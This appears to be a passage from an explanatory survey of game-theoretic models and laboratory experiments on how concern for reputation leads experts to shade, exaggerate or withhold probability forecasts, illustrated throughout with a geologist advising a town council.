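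The consequences are worse when several experts speak in turn. Suppose the prior is 50% and the first geologist says "more likely than not". With T at 0.5, this raises the council's estimate to 62.5%, which is outside the range in which the next geologist could be credible. The estimate then stays at 62.5%, even though she and everyone after her have evidence of their own. A listener who counted the experts' opinions would think the panel agreed, although only the first geologist had given the council any information.

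Some of these results depend on the kind of evidence the model assumes. Ottaviani and Sørensen construct a slightly different case in which three messages are possible. When signals follow a normal distribution, as in the growth example, an expert can always report the direction of her evidence, because very strong evidence is always possible and some experts therefore remain confident enough to dissent. The result that experts are not fully honest is much more general than the results that they are limited to two messages or stay silent when the prior is lopsided.

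Competition does not necessarily help either. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that an expert behaves as she would alone if she and her rivals speak at the same time, have independent evidence and are paid according to how their abilities compare. A contest that gives a single prize to the most accurate forecaster instead pushes forecasters to exaggerate their differences.

Marinovic and colleagues call it a paradox that the desire to look like a good forecaster leads to poor forecasts. They cite a report in *The Economist* that a sample of London dustmen had predicted key economic variables surprisingly well, and suggest that the dustmen had no reputation to protect. But this is only one sample, and the dustmen may have been lucky.

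All of this assumes that the council eventually sees the outcome. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *Supplementary Material on Reputational Cheap Talk*, also consider the case where it never does. The council can then judge the geologist only by whether her report fits what it already believed. Able experts' readings point toward the truth more often, so a report that agrees with the prior improves her reputation. Every geologist therefore sends the report that looks best, whatever her evidence, and the council learns nothing. The one exception is a perfectly balanced prior, where no report can change her reputation and she has no reason to lie or to tell the truth. If the slope will not be put to the test within the geologist's career, this version describes her position better than the one in which the council checks.

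### An expert who trusts herself more than the council does

Valsecchi's geologist makes two forecasts, and here she values her reputation during the first because she wants the second to persuade the council of what she believes. If the outcome makes the council suspect that she has a larger statistical bias, it will discount her second forecast more heavily. She is also sure that she has no such bias, whereas the expert in the previous model shared the council's doubts about her ability.

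If the first question is only a trial, the expert cares about her future reputation and not about the council's first decision. If the council initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely (an expected bias of 0.5) and the second round has two messages, the benefit she expects from that round is proportional to 1 − h², where h is the bias the council expects after the first outcome.

If she announces 30% and the council takes this as honest, the council puts the chance of a slip at 40%. Her expected bias then rises from 0.50 to 0.54 if the slope slips and falls to 0.47 if it holds. A slip changes the council's opinion more because the council considers it less likely. A rational council can't expect its opinion of her to change in a particular direction, so the 40% chance of a rise must balance the 60% chance of a fall, and the rise has to be larger. The formula 1 − h² adds to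 the imbalance because it makes her averse to risk, in the sense that each further increase in h lowers its value more than the last.

But she thinks the chance of a miss is 30%, not 40%, so she expects honest forecasts to improve her reputation on average. This gives her a reason to be bold. Whether it outweighs her reason for caution depends on how confident she is.

The table gives the best announcement for several beliefs when the prior is even and the council takes announcements literally. In the second column, expert and council share the same doubts about her ability, as in *Professional advice*. The other two columns follow from Valsecchi's equations with h at 0.5. (Probabilities above one half mirror those below it.)

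| Belief | Reputation only, shared doubts | Reputation only, expert sure of herself | First decision only, expert sure of herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | 41% | 30% |
| 30% | 40% | 32% | 10% |
| 20% | 33% | 21% | 0% |
| 10% | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| 5% | 19% | 0% | 0% |

In the third column, the geologist announces a probability closer to one half than her belief if that belief is between roughly 16% and 84%. Outside that range she exaggerates, and if she believes the chance is below about 7%, she announces 0%. According to Valsecchi's summary, an expert concerned only with reputation announces greater uncertainty than she feels, but in this example that holds for only about two-thirds of possible beliefs. A geologist who is nearly certain that the slope is safe exaggerates because she expects the council to be impressed when it holds and thinks the risk of embarrassment is small.

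Where she is cautious, the effect is small. An honest forecast of 30% improves her second-round prospects compared with saying 50%, and shading it to 32% increases that improvement by only slightly more than 1%. Her caution also depends on her aversion to risk. If her second-round benefit fell linearly as h rose, she would exaggerate slightly and announce 29% instead.

A better reputation makes her more cautious. With an expected bias of 0.2 and the same straight-line benefit, a geologist who believes 30% would announce about 37%. As h approaches zero, her announcement approaches the 40% in the second column. The council then sees her evidence much as she does, so she has less reason to expect a bold forecast to impress it.

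Once the council expects such behaviour, honesty gives way to a partition equilibrium here too. With four messages and h at 0.5, the motives produce very different intervals. (Valsecchi prints other cut-offs for this example, but these are the ones that satisfy her equations.)

| What the expert cares about | Cut-offs | Beliefs that lead to one of the two outer messages |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation only | 0.21, 0.50, 0.79 | 42% |
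| First decision only | 0.417, 0.50, 0.583 | 83% |

An expert who wants to protect her reputation uses the outer messages only when her belief is fairly extreme, and uses the inner messages whether she is moderately confident or nearly undecided. An expert who wants to influence the decision uses the outer messages most of the time, so it is hard to tell from them how confident she is.

The number of possible messages also differs. An expert who cares about the decision can still use any number of them. When she cares only about reputation, the vaguer of two neighbouring messages remains attractive because it is safer. If the intervals near one half were very thin, experts would switch to the vaguer message, so the partition is always finite.

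A limited set of messages can still be more useful to the council than an unlimited one. In this example, the expert who cares only about reputation uses four messages and gives the council 93% of the benefit of full honesty. The expert who cares about the decision gives it 85% with four messages and 86% with an unlimited number.

### When she cares about both the decision and her reputation

Most experts presumably care about both their reputation and the listener's decision. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's framework, adding a concern for the decision doesn't reverse the shading. The expert and her listener agree on how reliable she is, so an honest report would lead to the decision she wants, and her only reason to misreport is still her reputation. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if she gives reputation enough weight, she can again send at most two messages, or three when the prior is balanced.

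In Valsecchi's model, the two motives work against each other for most beliefs. A geologist who believes a slope has a 30% chance of slipping, and who cares only about the first decision, would announce 10% to offset the council's discount. If she also cares about her reputation and gives both rounds equal weight, she announces about 11%. She would lose more credibility with a forecast of 10% if the slope slipped, so she accepts slightly less influence now to limit that loss.

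In equilibrium, this restraint makes the intervals more equal. Valsecchi shows that both sides then expect to do better in the first round than they would without a second, provided the first round has more than two messages and the second conveys some information. With only two messages, the cut-off is at one half either way, and reputation can't improve on it.

The improvement is small in this example. With four messages, the lowest cut-off falls from 0.417 to about 0.413, and the council gets 85.7% of the benefit of full honesty instead of 85.4%. The effect is larger when the council is less sure about the geologist's bias, because one outcome then changes its opinion more. If the council had already made up its mind about her, she would have little reason to sound less certain.

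Reputation restrains the expert only if a bad miss harms her more than a mild one. Valsecchi remarks, without proving it, that if the council ended the relationship whenever its suspicion of the expert rose, the expert would consider only what she could gain in reputation and would go back to exaggerating. The reasoning is that a dismissed geologist loses the second round whether she said 40% or 4%, while a bold forecast that comes true still earns her more trust than a timid one.

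Her formulas support the remark for fairly confident experts. Suppose the council takes the first announcement literally, dismisses the geologist after any miss, and decides the second question without advice. A geologist who believes the probability is 30% then announces about 9%, compared with 11% when a miss only damages her reputation and 10% when reputation doesn't matter.

The threat of dismissal has the opposite effect on an undecided expert. If she announces exactly 50%, her forecast cannot count as a miss, so she is sure to keep her position. By the same formulas, a geologist whose belief is between about 37% and 63% does best to say 50%, even though she gives up all her influence over the first decision.

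## Models in which the expert's precision or motives are private

After twenty years of fieldwork, a geologist has probably learned how good her judgement is, and she knows who pays her. In the models so far, the council either knew as much about her ability as she did or openly disagreed with her about it, and it always knew what she wanted. If only she knows her ability or her motives, the council must use a single announcement to judge both the slope and how far to trust her.

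### Experts who know how good they are

Suppose half of all geologists are weak and half are able, each knows which she is, and the prior probability of a slip is one half. A weak geologist's evidence can leave her with any belief from 30% to 70%, and an able one's with any belief from 10% to 90%. Every belief within each range is equally likely. (These ranges correspond to abilities of 0.4 and 0.8 in a model by Ottaviani and Sørensen.)

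If the council takes announcements literally, an announcement of 85% proves that the geologist is able, because no weak geologist could believe it. An announcement of 60% lowers the council's probability that she is able from 50% to 33%. Both kinds of geologist can believe 60%, but weak ones are twice as likely to hold a belief near it, because their beliefs fall within a range half as wide.

The outcome doesn't change the council's judgement of the geologist's ability. If a weak and an able geologist both honestly believe 60%, the slope is 60% likely to slip in either case, so the council can't learn from what it does which of them spoke. A weak geologist who believes 55% therefore looks more able by saying 85%, even if the slope then holds. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that when ability varies continuously, every step toward 0% or 100% makes the expert look better.

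This reverses the temptation facing an expert who shares the council's doubts about her ability, but only if the council treats the number as her belief. If the council treats it as a raw survey result to be combined with the prior, even an expert who knows her ability wants to move it toward the prior. In one of Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, that temptation is weaker for more able experts.

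A council that expects exaggeration can't take 85% literally. In the simplest equilibrium, the geologist says only whether a slip is more or less likely than not. Her reputation for being able rises from 50% to 54% if she turns out to be right and falls to 43% if she is wrong, so she names the outcome she thinks more likely. On hearing "more likely than not", the council moves to 65%:

| Geologists who say "more likely than not" | Weak | Able |
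|---|---|---|
| Range of their beliefs | 50% to 70% | 50% to 90% |
| Their average belief | 60% | 70% |
| Belief the council adopts | 65% | 65% |
| Share whose belief is above 65% | 25% | 62.5% |

The council's belief is on average five points too high for the weak geologists and five points too low for the able ones. Able geologists hold strong beliefs more often, but they send the same message as weak ones, which pulls the council's belief back toward the prior. A researcher who saw only the council's beliefs and the outcomes would find perfect calibration.

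An expert who privately knows her ability can also contradict a strong prior. At a prior of 80%, a geologist as unsure of her ability as the council could tell it nothing. If she knows her ability, there is an equilibrium in which she says either "lower than you think" or "higher than you think". With the abilities above, she says "lower" if she puts the chance of a slip below about 77% and "higher" if she puts it above that. The council's belief then moves to 65% or 87%. Dissent is a sign of ability, because only good evidence can move a belief far from such a prior. Her reputation therefore falls only to 46% if she says "lower" and the slope slips, compared with 41% if she says "higher" and the slope holds. This is why she says "lower" even when she thinks a slip is 75% likely.

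### Early boldness and later stubbornness

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, study a manager who makes repeated investment decisions on one project and wants to look like a fast learner. At first he exaggerates his own information. Later he becomes too conservative and won't change his investments when new information arrives.

A geologist assessing one slope over many years could behave in the same way. Suppose her first survey should move her from 50% to 60%. A better geologist would learn more from the survey and move further, so she announces 70% to seem better. Later, new readings bring her belief back down to 50%. Dropping twenty points would suggest she had misjudged the slope at first, so she announces 65%. Both announcements are more extreme than her belief, although the first overreacts to the evidence and the second underreacts to it.

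In this model, the manager exaggerates even when observers understand that he does. Ottaviani and Sørensen attribute the difference from their own model to the manager's control over the decision. His investments affect his own payoff, which limits how much he exaggerates, and observers can infer what he knows from them. An expert who only talks has no such limit, and her messages become vague rather than exaggerated.

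Field evidence does not obviously fit the pattern. Smirnov and Starkov (2020), in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, cite one study by Hong, Kubik and Solomon and another by Lamont in which forecasters made more extreme predictions as they became older and more established. But these studies don't test the model directly, because it follows one manager on one project, while an established forecaster keeps facing new questions.

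In other models, revising a forecast is a sign of ability. In *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*, Lukyanov (2026) builds on a model by Li in which the more able expert follows new evidence that contradicts her first report, while the weaker one sometimes repeats hers. Repeating a first forecast that proves right improves the weaker expert's reputation, so she keeps it if she still thinks it likely enough. Lukyanov asks whether an expert should see a colleague's forecast before deciding whether to revise her own.

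Two experts each report twice, and a platform may show one of them the other's first report. The decision maker eventually sees all the reports, so the platform controls only what that expert knows when she revises. Suppose her second reading cancels her first, leaving her at 50%, and her colleague's first report is right 70% of the time. If she learns that the colleague agreed with her first forecast, she becomes 70% confident in it and will probably stand by it, in which case the decision maker never learns that her second reading contradicted it.

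If the platform hides everything, its silence leaves the expert's belief in her first forecast at 50%. If it reveals half of all agreements and no disagreements, silence becomes mild evidence that her colleague disagreed, and her belief falls to 43%. Under the conditions of Lukyanov's main theorem, the best policy is to reveal just enough agreements to make the weaker expert revise her forecast after silence, and never to reveal a disagreement.

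In Lukyanov's illustration, the policy produces only about three more correct decisions per thousand than full disclosure. This comparison assumes that a missed event and a false alarm are equally harmful. If a missed event is nine times as harmful, complete secrecy does better than this policy. In another equilibrium, both experts ignore their evidence and feedback is useless.

### Why checking the outcome does not produce "I don't know"

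Sometimes an honest expert would have to say she doesn't know, either because she is incompetent or because nobody could know. Backus and Little (2018) model both possibilities in *I Don't Know*. In their model, a good expert learns whether the question is answerable and, if it is, learns the answer, while a bad expert learns neither.

Suppose half of experts are good, half of questions are answerable, and a slip has a 50% chance of happening. The council expects experts who don't know the answer to say so, which means every bad expert and every good expert whose question is unanswerable. Admitting ignorance therefore lowers an expert's reputation, the council's estimate of the chance that she is good, from 50% to 33%.

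If an uninformed expert guesses right, the council takes her for an informed one and her reputation rises to 100%. If she guesses wrong, the council learns that she was guessing. But a good expert facing an unanswerable question knows as little about the outcome as a bad one, so a wrong guess gives the council no reason to lower her reputation below 33%. Guessing therefore gives her an average reputation of 67%, which is higher than she would get by admitting her ignorance, so no uninformed expert admits it.

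Backus and Little conclude that checking outcomes is never enough to make experts honest, but this depends on how harshly the council can judge a wrong guess. Suppose nine experts in ten are good, so that an expert who says "I don't know" is left with a reputation of 82%. If the council treated every wrong guess as proof of incompetence, guessing would lead to an average reputation of only 50%, and experts would admit ignorance. Backus and Little rule out this threat as not credible, because good and bad experts who don't know the answer are in the same position and should be equally likely to guess. A council known to overreact to errors could still get honest answers.

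The incentives change if the council finds out whether the question was answerable. A good expert would never answer an unanswerable question, so anyone who does so reveals that she is bad. Bad experts now run a risk whatever they say. With the original numbers, half of them guess and half say "I don't know". An expert who says "I don't know" has a reputation of 67% if the question was unanswerable and 0% if it was answerable. An expert who gives an answer faces the reverse. Good experts know which case they are in, so they can safely admit ignorance when nobody could have known. (They also need a small stake in the decision, or they would have no reason to name the right outcome when they know it.)

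This kind of check is practical for long-range forecasts because a second geologist can inspect the boreholes and judge whether anyone could have forecast the slope from them, without waiting thirty years. Backus and Little compare this to peer review, and suggest that other experts should manage the experts who work on hard questions. The check works only if the reviewer is competent and has no reason to protect a colleague. The model also allows only certainty or complete ignorance, so we can't use it to predict whether an expert who believes the probability is 70% would announce 70% or 90%.

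### When an expert chooses to speak

An expert can also delay a prediction. In a later version of *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, Smirnov and Starkov (2026) study an analyst who may make one prediction before a fixed date on which everyone learns the outcome. A competent analyst may discover the answer before then, but a quack never does. The analyst knows which type he is and cares about his reputation in every period.

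Take two periods and start with an even chance that the analyst is competent. A competent analyst has a 50% chance of learning the answer in the first period and, if he doesn't, another 50% chance in the second. He speaks as soon as he knows. If his payoff in each period is the square of the odds that he is competent, Smirnov and Starkov's equations give these reputations:

| What the analyst does | Before the outcome | If right | If wrong |
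|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts in the first period | 48.8% | 65.6% | 0% |
| Predicts in the second period | 47.3% | 64.2% | 0% |
| Never predicts | 56.0% | unchanged | unchanged |

Early predictions must earn more credit when they prove right, or a competent analyst who already knew the answer would wait. The quack, who can only guess, must be willing to speak in either period or to stay silent. If quacks never spoke early, for example, an early prediction would prove competence, and every quack would want to make one. Since a late prediction earns less credit, a quack will wait only if silence benefits him in the meantime. Silence therefore raises his reputation, to 51.3% after the first period and 56% after the second.

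Early predictions are also more informative, since competent analysts make a larger share of them. Smirnov and Starkov cite research on the same pattern in earnings forecasts. Others have explained it by late forecasters copying early ones, but Smirnov and Starkov's model produces it with only one analyst, who has no one to copy. The differences in this example are slight, however, with early predictions right 74.4% of the time and late ones 73.7%.

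A prediction can raise or lower an expert's reputation, so the model works only if rewards grow steeply with reputation, as they do for star fund managers. Without such rewards, quacks would rather stay silent, and experts could make predictions only at a single agreed date.

Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, examines the opposite case, in which an expert loses more from looking worse than he gains from looking better. This expert doesn't know whether he is competent. He can tell a client simply to act, or to act only under a stated condition. The condition is useful if he is competent and worthless if he is not. In one example, it raises a competent expert's success rate from 50% to 90%, and the client initially believes there is a 25% chance that the expert is competent. If he states the condition, the client's estimate rises to 37.5% when the advice works and falls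 to about 6% when it fails. If he gives the simple advice, the estimate stays at 25% whether or not the advice works. An expert who cares enough about his reputation therefore leaves the condition out, even though it would help the client.

### Choosing between an expert and a quack

In the models so far, the listener only forms an opinion of the expert. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, a judge hears two speakers at the same time and must choose one. One speaker knows the true value of some quantity between −1 and 1, and the other knows nothing about it. The judge has her own estimate, which is off by at most a known margin. Each speaker only wants to be chosen.

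The judge knows that a speaker is the quack if his claim is further from her estimate than the margin allows. Moderate claims are more likely to pass this test. With a margin of 0.5, a quack passes half the time if he says "0" but only a quarter of the time if he says "1". If the judge tossed a coin whenever both speakers passed, they would move their claims toward the middle, as in the earlier models of reputation.

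The judge can prevent this by choosing the more extreme of two plausible claims. This rule need not lead the expert to exaggerate, because his true claim always passes the test, while an exaggerated one might fail. In the equilibrium that is best for the judge, the expert tells the truth, and the quack matches him by spreading his claims evenly over the whole range. When conditions are less uniform, the expert still tells the truth, but the quack shifts toward moderate claims.

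"Extreme" here means an unusual value of the quantity, not a probability near 0 or 1. The result also depends on the judge's independent estimate. The paper's main application is to people who compare two chatbot answers and reward the better one, and they often know enough to catch some errors. A town council with no geological knowledge can't use the rule.

### Enemies who tell the truth for a while

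The experts in these models may hide their ignorance, but none of them wants the listener to make a bad decision. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) allows for an expert who does. The listener repeatedly takes advice from someone who may be a "friend" or an "enemy". According to Valsecchi's survey, the listener can verify the information after each round.

Suppose the adviser knows for certain whether each of two slopes will slip. She is either a friend, who tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains the square of the distance between the council's level of precaution and the right level. The council believes there is an 80% chance that she is a friend. Its decisions about the two slopes may differ in importance.

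An enemy has no reason to be truthful about the second slope. The council knows this, so if she says "slip" it raises its probability of a slip only to 80%, and when the slope holds she gains 0.8², or 0.64. If she has already lied about the first slope, the council ignores her and stays at 50%, and she gains only 0.25. Telling the truth about the first slope therefore gains her an extra 0.39 on the second, while a lie about the first that the council fully believed would gain her 1. She always tells the truth about the first slope if the second decision is at least 2.6 times as important as the first. She always lies about it if the first decision is more than 1.25 times as important as the second. Between these limits she sometimes lies.

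An adviser's accurate record on small questions is weak evidence about what she will say on a large one, because a patient enemy builds the same record as a friend. The council still benefits from the enemy's true reports until she lies. If the adviser's own evidence is imperfect, a wrong report no longer proves that she lied, so an enemy can lie with less risk of exposure. A later model by Bénabou and Laroque covers this case, and its enemy alternates between building credibility and exploiting it.

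### Honest experts who avoid sounding biased

In both of those models the friend always tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, asks whether she would, and finds that it depends on what the other type of adviser wants. The friend can be honest without resembling an enemy who wants every decision to be wrong, because such an enemy favours no particular message. But a biased adviser who always wants the same decision favours the message that supports it, so a well-meaning adviser who sends that message will look biased too.

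Suppose half of all geologists are unbiased and the rest secretly work for drainage firms and always want more precaution. A survey reads either "slip" or "hold" and is right 75% of the time. The firms' geologists say "slip" whatever they find, which is their best strategy if they care equally about the present decision and one later decision. If the unbiased geologists are honest, Morris's formulas give the following reputations, starting from 50%:

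| Report | What the slope does | Chance that she is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| "Hold" | either | 100% |
| "Slip" | slips | 43% |
| "Slip" | holds | 20% |

An unbiased geologist who warns that the slope will slip damages her reputation even if she is right, because the firms' geologists would have given the same warning. She therefore has a reason to say the slope will hold even when her survey indicates that it will slip. She may care about her reputation only because she wants the council to believe her next time, not out of vanity or concern for her fees.

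The lie makes the present decision worse by her own estimate. She believes a slip is 75% likely, but the council would set precaution at 0.25 after "hold" instead of 0.58 after "slip". With squared losses, she does better to lie only if the later decision is about twelve times as important as the present one. Morris points out that the motive can silence advisers completely only when the current decision matters relatively little. A longer career gives an adviser more later decisions to consider, but it doesn't necessarily strengthen the motive, because she also has time to earn trust by being honest.

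Once some unbiased geologists say "hold" against their evidence, the council gives that word less weight. A false "hold" then does less harm to the current decision, which makes it more tempting. If the later decision is important enough, unbiased geologists care so much about appearing unbiased that no informative equilibrium exists. The council then learns nothing from either message, including whether the geologist is biased.

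The council may still be better off judging its advisers. Biased advisers who care about their reputation sometimes restrain themselves, and the council may learn whom to trust. Morris shows that these gains can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest warnings. *Good Lies (2019)* adds uncertainty about ability to uncertainty about bias, and finds that lying can also help the decision maker. If everyone told the truth, she would learn only which experts were able. When biased experts do most of the lying, their lies help her identify them, which can be worth more than the accurate advice she loses now.

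The direction of the distortion depends on which bias listeners suspect. If they suspect only a bias toward alarm, well-meaning experts play down danger. If they suspect some experts of wanting too much precaution and others of wanting too little, well-meaning experts can be honest if only two reports are possible. With more possible reports, Morris expects messages to cluster in the middle. A panel of well-meaning experts could then express more uncertainty than its members feel, because none of them wants to sound biased in either direction.

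### A preference bias of unknown size

Private motives limit communication even when nobody thinks about the future. In *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, Morgan and Stocken (2003) study investors who don't know whether an analyst wants to inform them or has other incentives. They find that any such uncertainty prevents analysts from fully revealing what they know. Analysts whose interests match the investors' can sometimes convey bad news credibly, but never good news. Broad categories like brokerages' "buy" and "sell" can arise in equilibrium.

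A simple version with the geologist shows why. Her belief is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the council sets precaution equal to its own estimate of that belief. A share k of geologists always want as much precaution as possible, and the others want what the council wants. The first group always sends whichever message produces the most precaution. In one equilibrium, an unbiased geologist can convey any belief below a certain ceiling exactly, and those with higher beliefs send the same message as the biased group. The ceiling is

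1/(1 + √k).

At this level, the council's estimate after hearing the top message equals the ceiling, so an unbiased geologist at the boundary is indifferent between the two ways of reporting.

| Share of geologists who always want maximum precaution | Highest belief the council reaches |
|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 76% |
| 50% | 59% |

A small suspicion of bias has a large effect, as a small doubt about the expert's accuracy did. If one geologist in a hundred is biased in this way, an honest colleague who is certain of a landslide can raise the council's probability of one only to 91%. Yet the council fully believes her reassurances even if half of all geologists are biased. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a large bias that the council knows about blocks all communication, but a council that is unsure whether the expert is biased can still learn a great deal when the news is good.

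Requiring experts to declare their interests may not lead them to disclose more, even when their evidence is verifiable. Onuchic (2025), in *Advisors with hidden motives*, analyses such a rule for advisers who can disclose evidence of this kind to a buyer. The rule's effect on how much they disclose depends on how the buyer's demand responds to what they reveal.

### The models compared

The table lists the main models discussed so far. The last column compares the announcement, or the belief it induces, with the expert's own belief. "Literal" means the listener takes the announcement at face value.

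| Model | What is private | What the expert wants | Does the listener see the outcome? | Distortion relative to the expert's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawford and Sobel | Belief | More precaution than the listener wants | Makes no difference | Literal: too high. Equilibrium: high beliefs pooled most |
| Valsecchi, final forecast | Belief | A listener who shares her belief | Too late to matter | Literal: over-extreme. Equilibrium: strong beliefs pooled |
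| Kawamura, underconfident sender | Signal | A listener who reacts less strongly | Makes no difference | Literal: overstated uncertainty. Equilibrium: middling signals pooled |
| Ottaviani and Sørensen, ability unknown to both | Evidence | To look accurate | Yes | Literal: shaded toward what the listener expects. Equilibrium: direction only, or nothing |
| Ottaviani and Sørensen, ability known to the expert | Evidence and ability | To look able | Yes | Literal: over-extreme. Equilibrium: able experts often pulled back toward the prior |
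| Prendergast and Stole | Evidence and speed of learning | To look like a fast learner | No | Overreacts at first, later refuses to revise |
| Lukyanov | Evidence and ability | To look able | Yes | Weaker experts may repeat a first forecast against new evidence |
| Backus and Little | Evidence, ability and whether the question is answerable | To look competent | Yes, and in one version also whether the question was answerable | Over-extreme guesses instead of "I don't know"; fewer if the listener can check answerability |
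| Smirnov and Starkov | Evidence and competence | A high reputation in every period | Yes, on a fixed date | Quacks make confident predictions without evidence |
| Davies | A condition that may improve the advice | Good decisions and a safe reputation | Yes | Leaves out useful conditions |
| *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* | The true value and who knows it | To be chosen | No, but has a rough estimate | None for the expert; the quack may move toward moderate claims |
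| Sobel | Evidence and whether she is a friend or an enemy | Good decisions (friend) or bad ones (enemy) | Yes | The enemy is truthful until a lie pays |
| Morris | Evidence and bias | Good decisions now and later (unbiased type) | Yes | Unbiased experts avoid the message that biased ones favour |
| Morgan and Stocken | Evidence and incentives | To inform, or to push the listener one way | Makes no difference | Strong beliefs in the direction of the suspected bias don't fully get through |

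## Laboratory experiments on confident and cautious advice

When a working geologist announces a 70% probability, nobody else knows what she believes. In a laboratory, researchers can give participants a known piece of evidence, calculate what they ought to believe and compare that with what they say. Researchers can also change one incentive at a time. But participants play for small sums, usually learn the outcome within minutes and have no career to protect.

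### Reporting to someone who will see the outcome

In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) built a laboratory version of the game in which an expert gives a yes-or-no report and wants to look well informed. They used balls with a visible shell and a hidden core, each either blue or orange. The core represents the outcome, and the shell represents the expert's evidence. Each ball comes from one of two equally likely urns. In the informative urn, every shell matches its core. In the uninformative urn, a shell is equally likely to be blue or orange whatever the colour of its core.

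One participant, the reporter, sees the shell but not the urn, and announces "blue" or "orange". Another, the evaluator, hears the report, sees the core and estimates the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earns one euro cent for each percentage point of that estimate, and the evaluator earns more for accurate estimates. To keep the game simple, reporters with a blue shell must say "blue", so only those with an orange shell can misreport.

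The main treatment varied how uncertain the outcome was. In some rounds six in ten cores were blue, and in others eight in ten were. When six in ten are blue, an orange shell means the core is 67% likely to be orange, and a reporter whom the evaluator trusts does best to say "orange". When eight in ten are blue, a core with an orange shell is still 57% likely to be blue, so the reporter does better to say "blue" whatever the evaluator expects. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium only in the six-in-ten rounds. Those rounds also have another equilibrium, in which everybody says "blue" and evaluators learn nothing from the reports.

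Ninety-four people took part, each playing 64 rounds in a fixed role with a new random partner every time. Once reporters had some experience of each treatment, they chose the honest plan 49% of the time with six blue cores and 37% of the time with eight, a difference in the predicted direction. About 41% of reporters mostly misreported in both treatments, and another 15% were mostly honest with six blue cores and mostly dishonest with eight. Both patterns are consistent with equilibrium. A further 30% were mostly honest in both treatments, perhaps because they disliked lying, and this pattern is not consistent with equilibrium.

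The evaluators made a systematic mistake. The table gives their average estimates after a report of "blue" and the estimates a perfect reasoner who knew how often reporters were honest would have made.

| Report of "blue" | Six blue cores: actual | Six: correct | Eight blue cores: actual | Eight: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proves right | 54% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Proves wrong | 35% | 40% | 30% | 44% |
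| Difference | 19 points | 17 points | 26 points | 11 points |

With eight blue cores, more reporters said "blue" regardless of what they had seen, so a report's accuracy revealed less about the reporter's evidence. Evaluators should have reacted less to accuracy, but they reacted more. Meloso and colleagues show that people would behave this way if they took a correct report as a sign of honesty and an incorrect one as a sign of lying.

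This overreaction weakens the incentive to misreport, because a reporter who falsely says "blue" loses more when the core turns out to be orange. With eight blue cores, a reporter holding an orange shell still gained about 10 points on average by saying "blue". Based on the figures in the table, the gain would have been about 15 points if evaluators had judged those reports correctly.

To find out why honesty was so rare with six blue cores, Meloso and colleagues replaced the evaluators with computer programs. One program always treated reporters as honest. Among the 47 people who faced it, the share choosing the honest plan rose to about 66% with six blue cores and stayed at about a third with eight. Another program started with a neutral estimate of reporters' honesty and updated it from experience. The 48 people who faced it behaved just like those who faced human evaluators. Reporters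 could evidently work out when honesty was the better choice, but many didn't choose it when the listener's trust was in doubt.

Meloso and colleagues point out that in experiments based on Crawford and Sobel's model, senders usually reveal more than the theory predicts. In this experiment, they revealed less than they could have in the honest equilibrium. People who want to look competent may therefore reveal less of what they know, even if they would not lie to influence a decision.

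This is good evidence that people bend their reports toward the expected outcome, because the researchers knew exactly what each reporter had seen. It doesn't show whether an expert who believes 70% would announce 60%, since reporters had no way to express degrees of confidence. "Ability" was also determined by chance, with a new urn draw for each round, so nobody had a lasting reputation to protect or much reason to feel ashamed of an error. An expert whose career can end after a single bad forecast faces a different kind of risk, as well as a larger one.

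*Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) reports an experiment in which leaders knew more than their followers about the returns on a joint investment and often stood to gain more from it. To protect their credibility, the leaders sometimes refrained from recommending the investment even when they could have profited from doing so.

### Do listeners reward confidence?

In the models, confidence impresses a listener only if it is evidence of something else. Real listeners may be impressed by confidence itself, and an expert who knew this would have a simpler reason to exaggerate.

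Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students in three experiments to compare two fictional financial advisers. Each adviser gave the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One gave moderate, reasonably well-calibrated probabilities, and the other gave more extreme, overconfident ones. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers assessed 24 stocks and both were right about the same number of them, but two-thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one.

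The two advisers made the same number of correct calls, but the extreme adviser was overconfident, which worsened his Brier score. Students still thought that he knew more, and in the third experiment they also thought he had made more correct calls. Price and Stone call this the *confidence heuristic*, a rule of thumb by which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is more often right.

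If advisers generally report what they believe, those with better evidence will give more extreme probabilities, so a listener with nothing else to go on should prefer the more confident adviser. The students' mistake was to apply this rule of thumb to advisers whose results they could have compared. But they were judging invented advisers side by side, which made differences in confidence easier to notice than they would be for a client who hears only one geologist.

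Confidence can also hurt a witness's credibility if something they were sure of turns out to be wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on testimony. In one, described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants read about two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible.

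MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)*, followed this with two experiments in which participants chose between opposing witnesses. Participants preferred the witness who was confident when right and hesitant when wrong, a pattern these psychologists call calibration, using the word more loosely than forecasters do. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom participants believed. Judging calibration seems to take some maturity. In four experiments reported in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged five and six used an informant's confidence and accuracy to decide whom to trust, but only adults also considered whether the two went together.

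Listeners rewarded overconfidence in the stock experiments and punished it in the witness experiments. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that this was because accuracy was easier to check in the witness experiments. An error in a short piece of testimony is easy to notice, while comparing two sets of stock forecasts takes effort.

In Sah and colleagues' first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Participants divided their confidence among fourteen ten-pound weight ranges, heard an adviser's opinion and could then revise their estimates. The researchers told them that the adviser had seen full-body pictures. Better estimates earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

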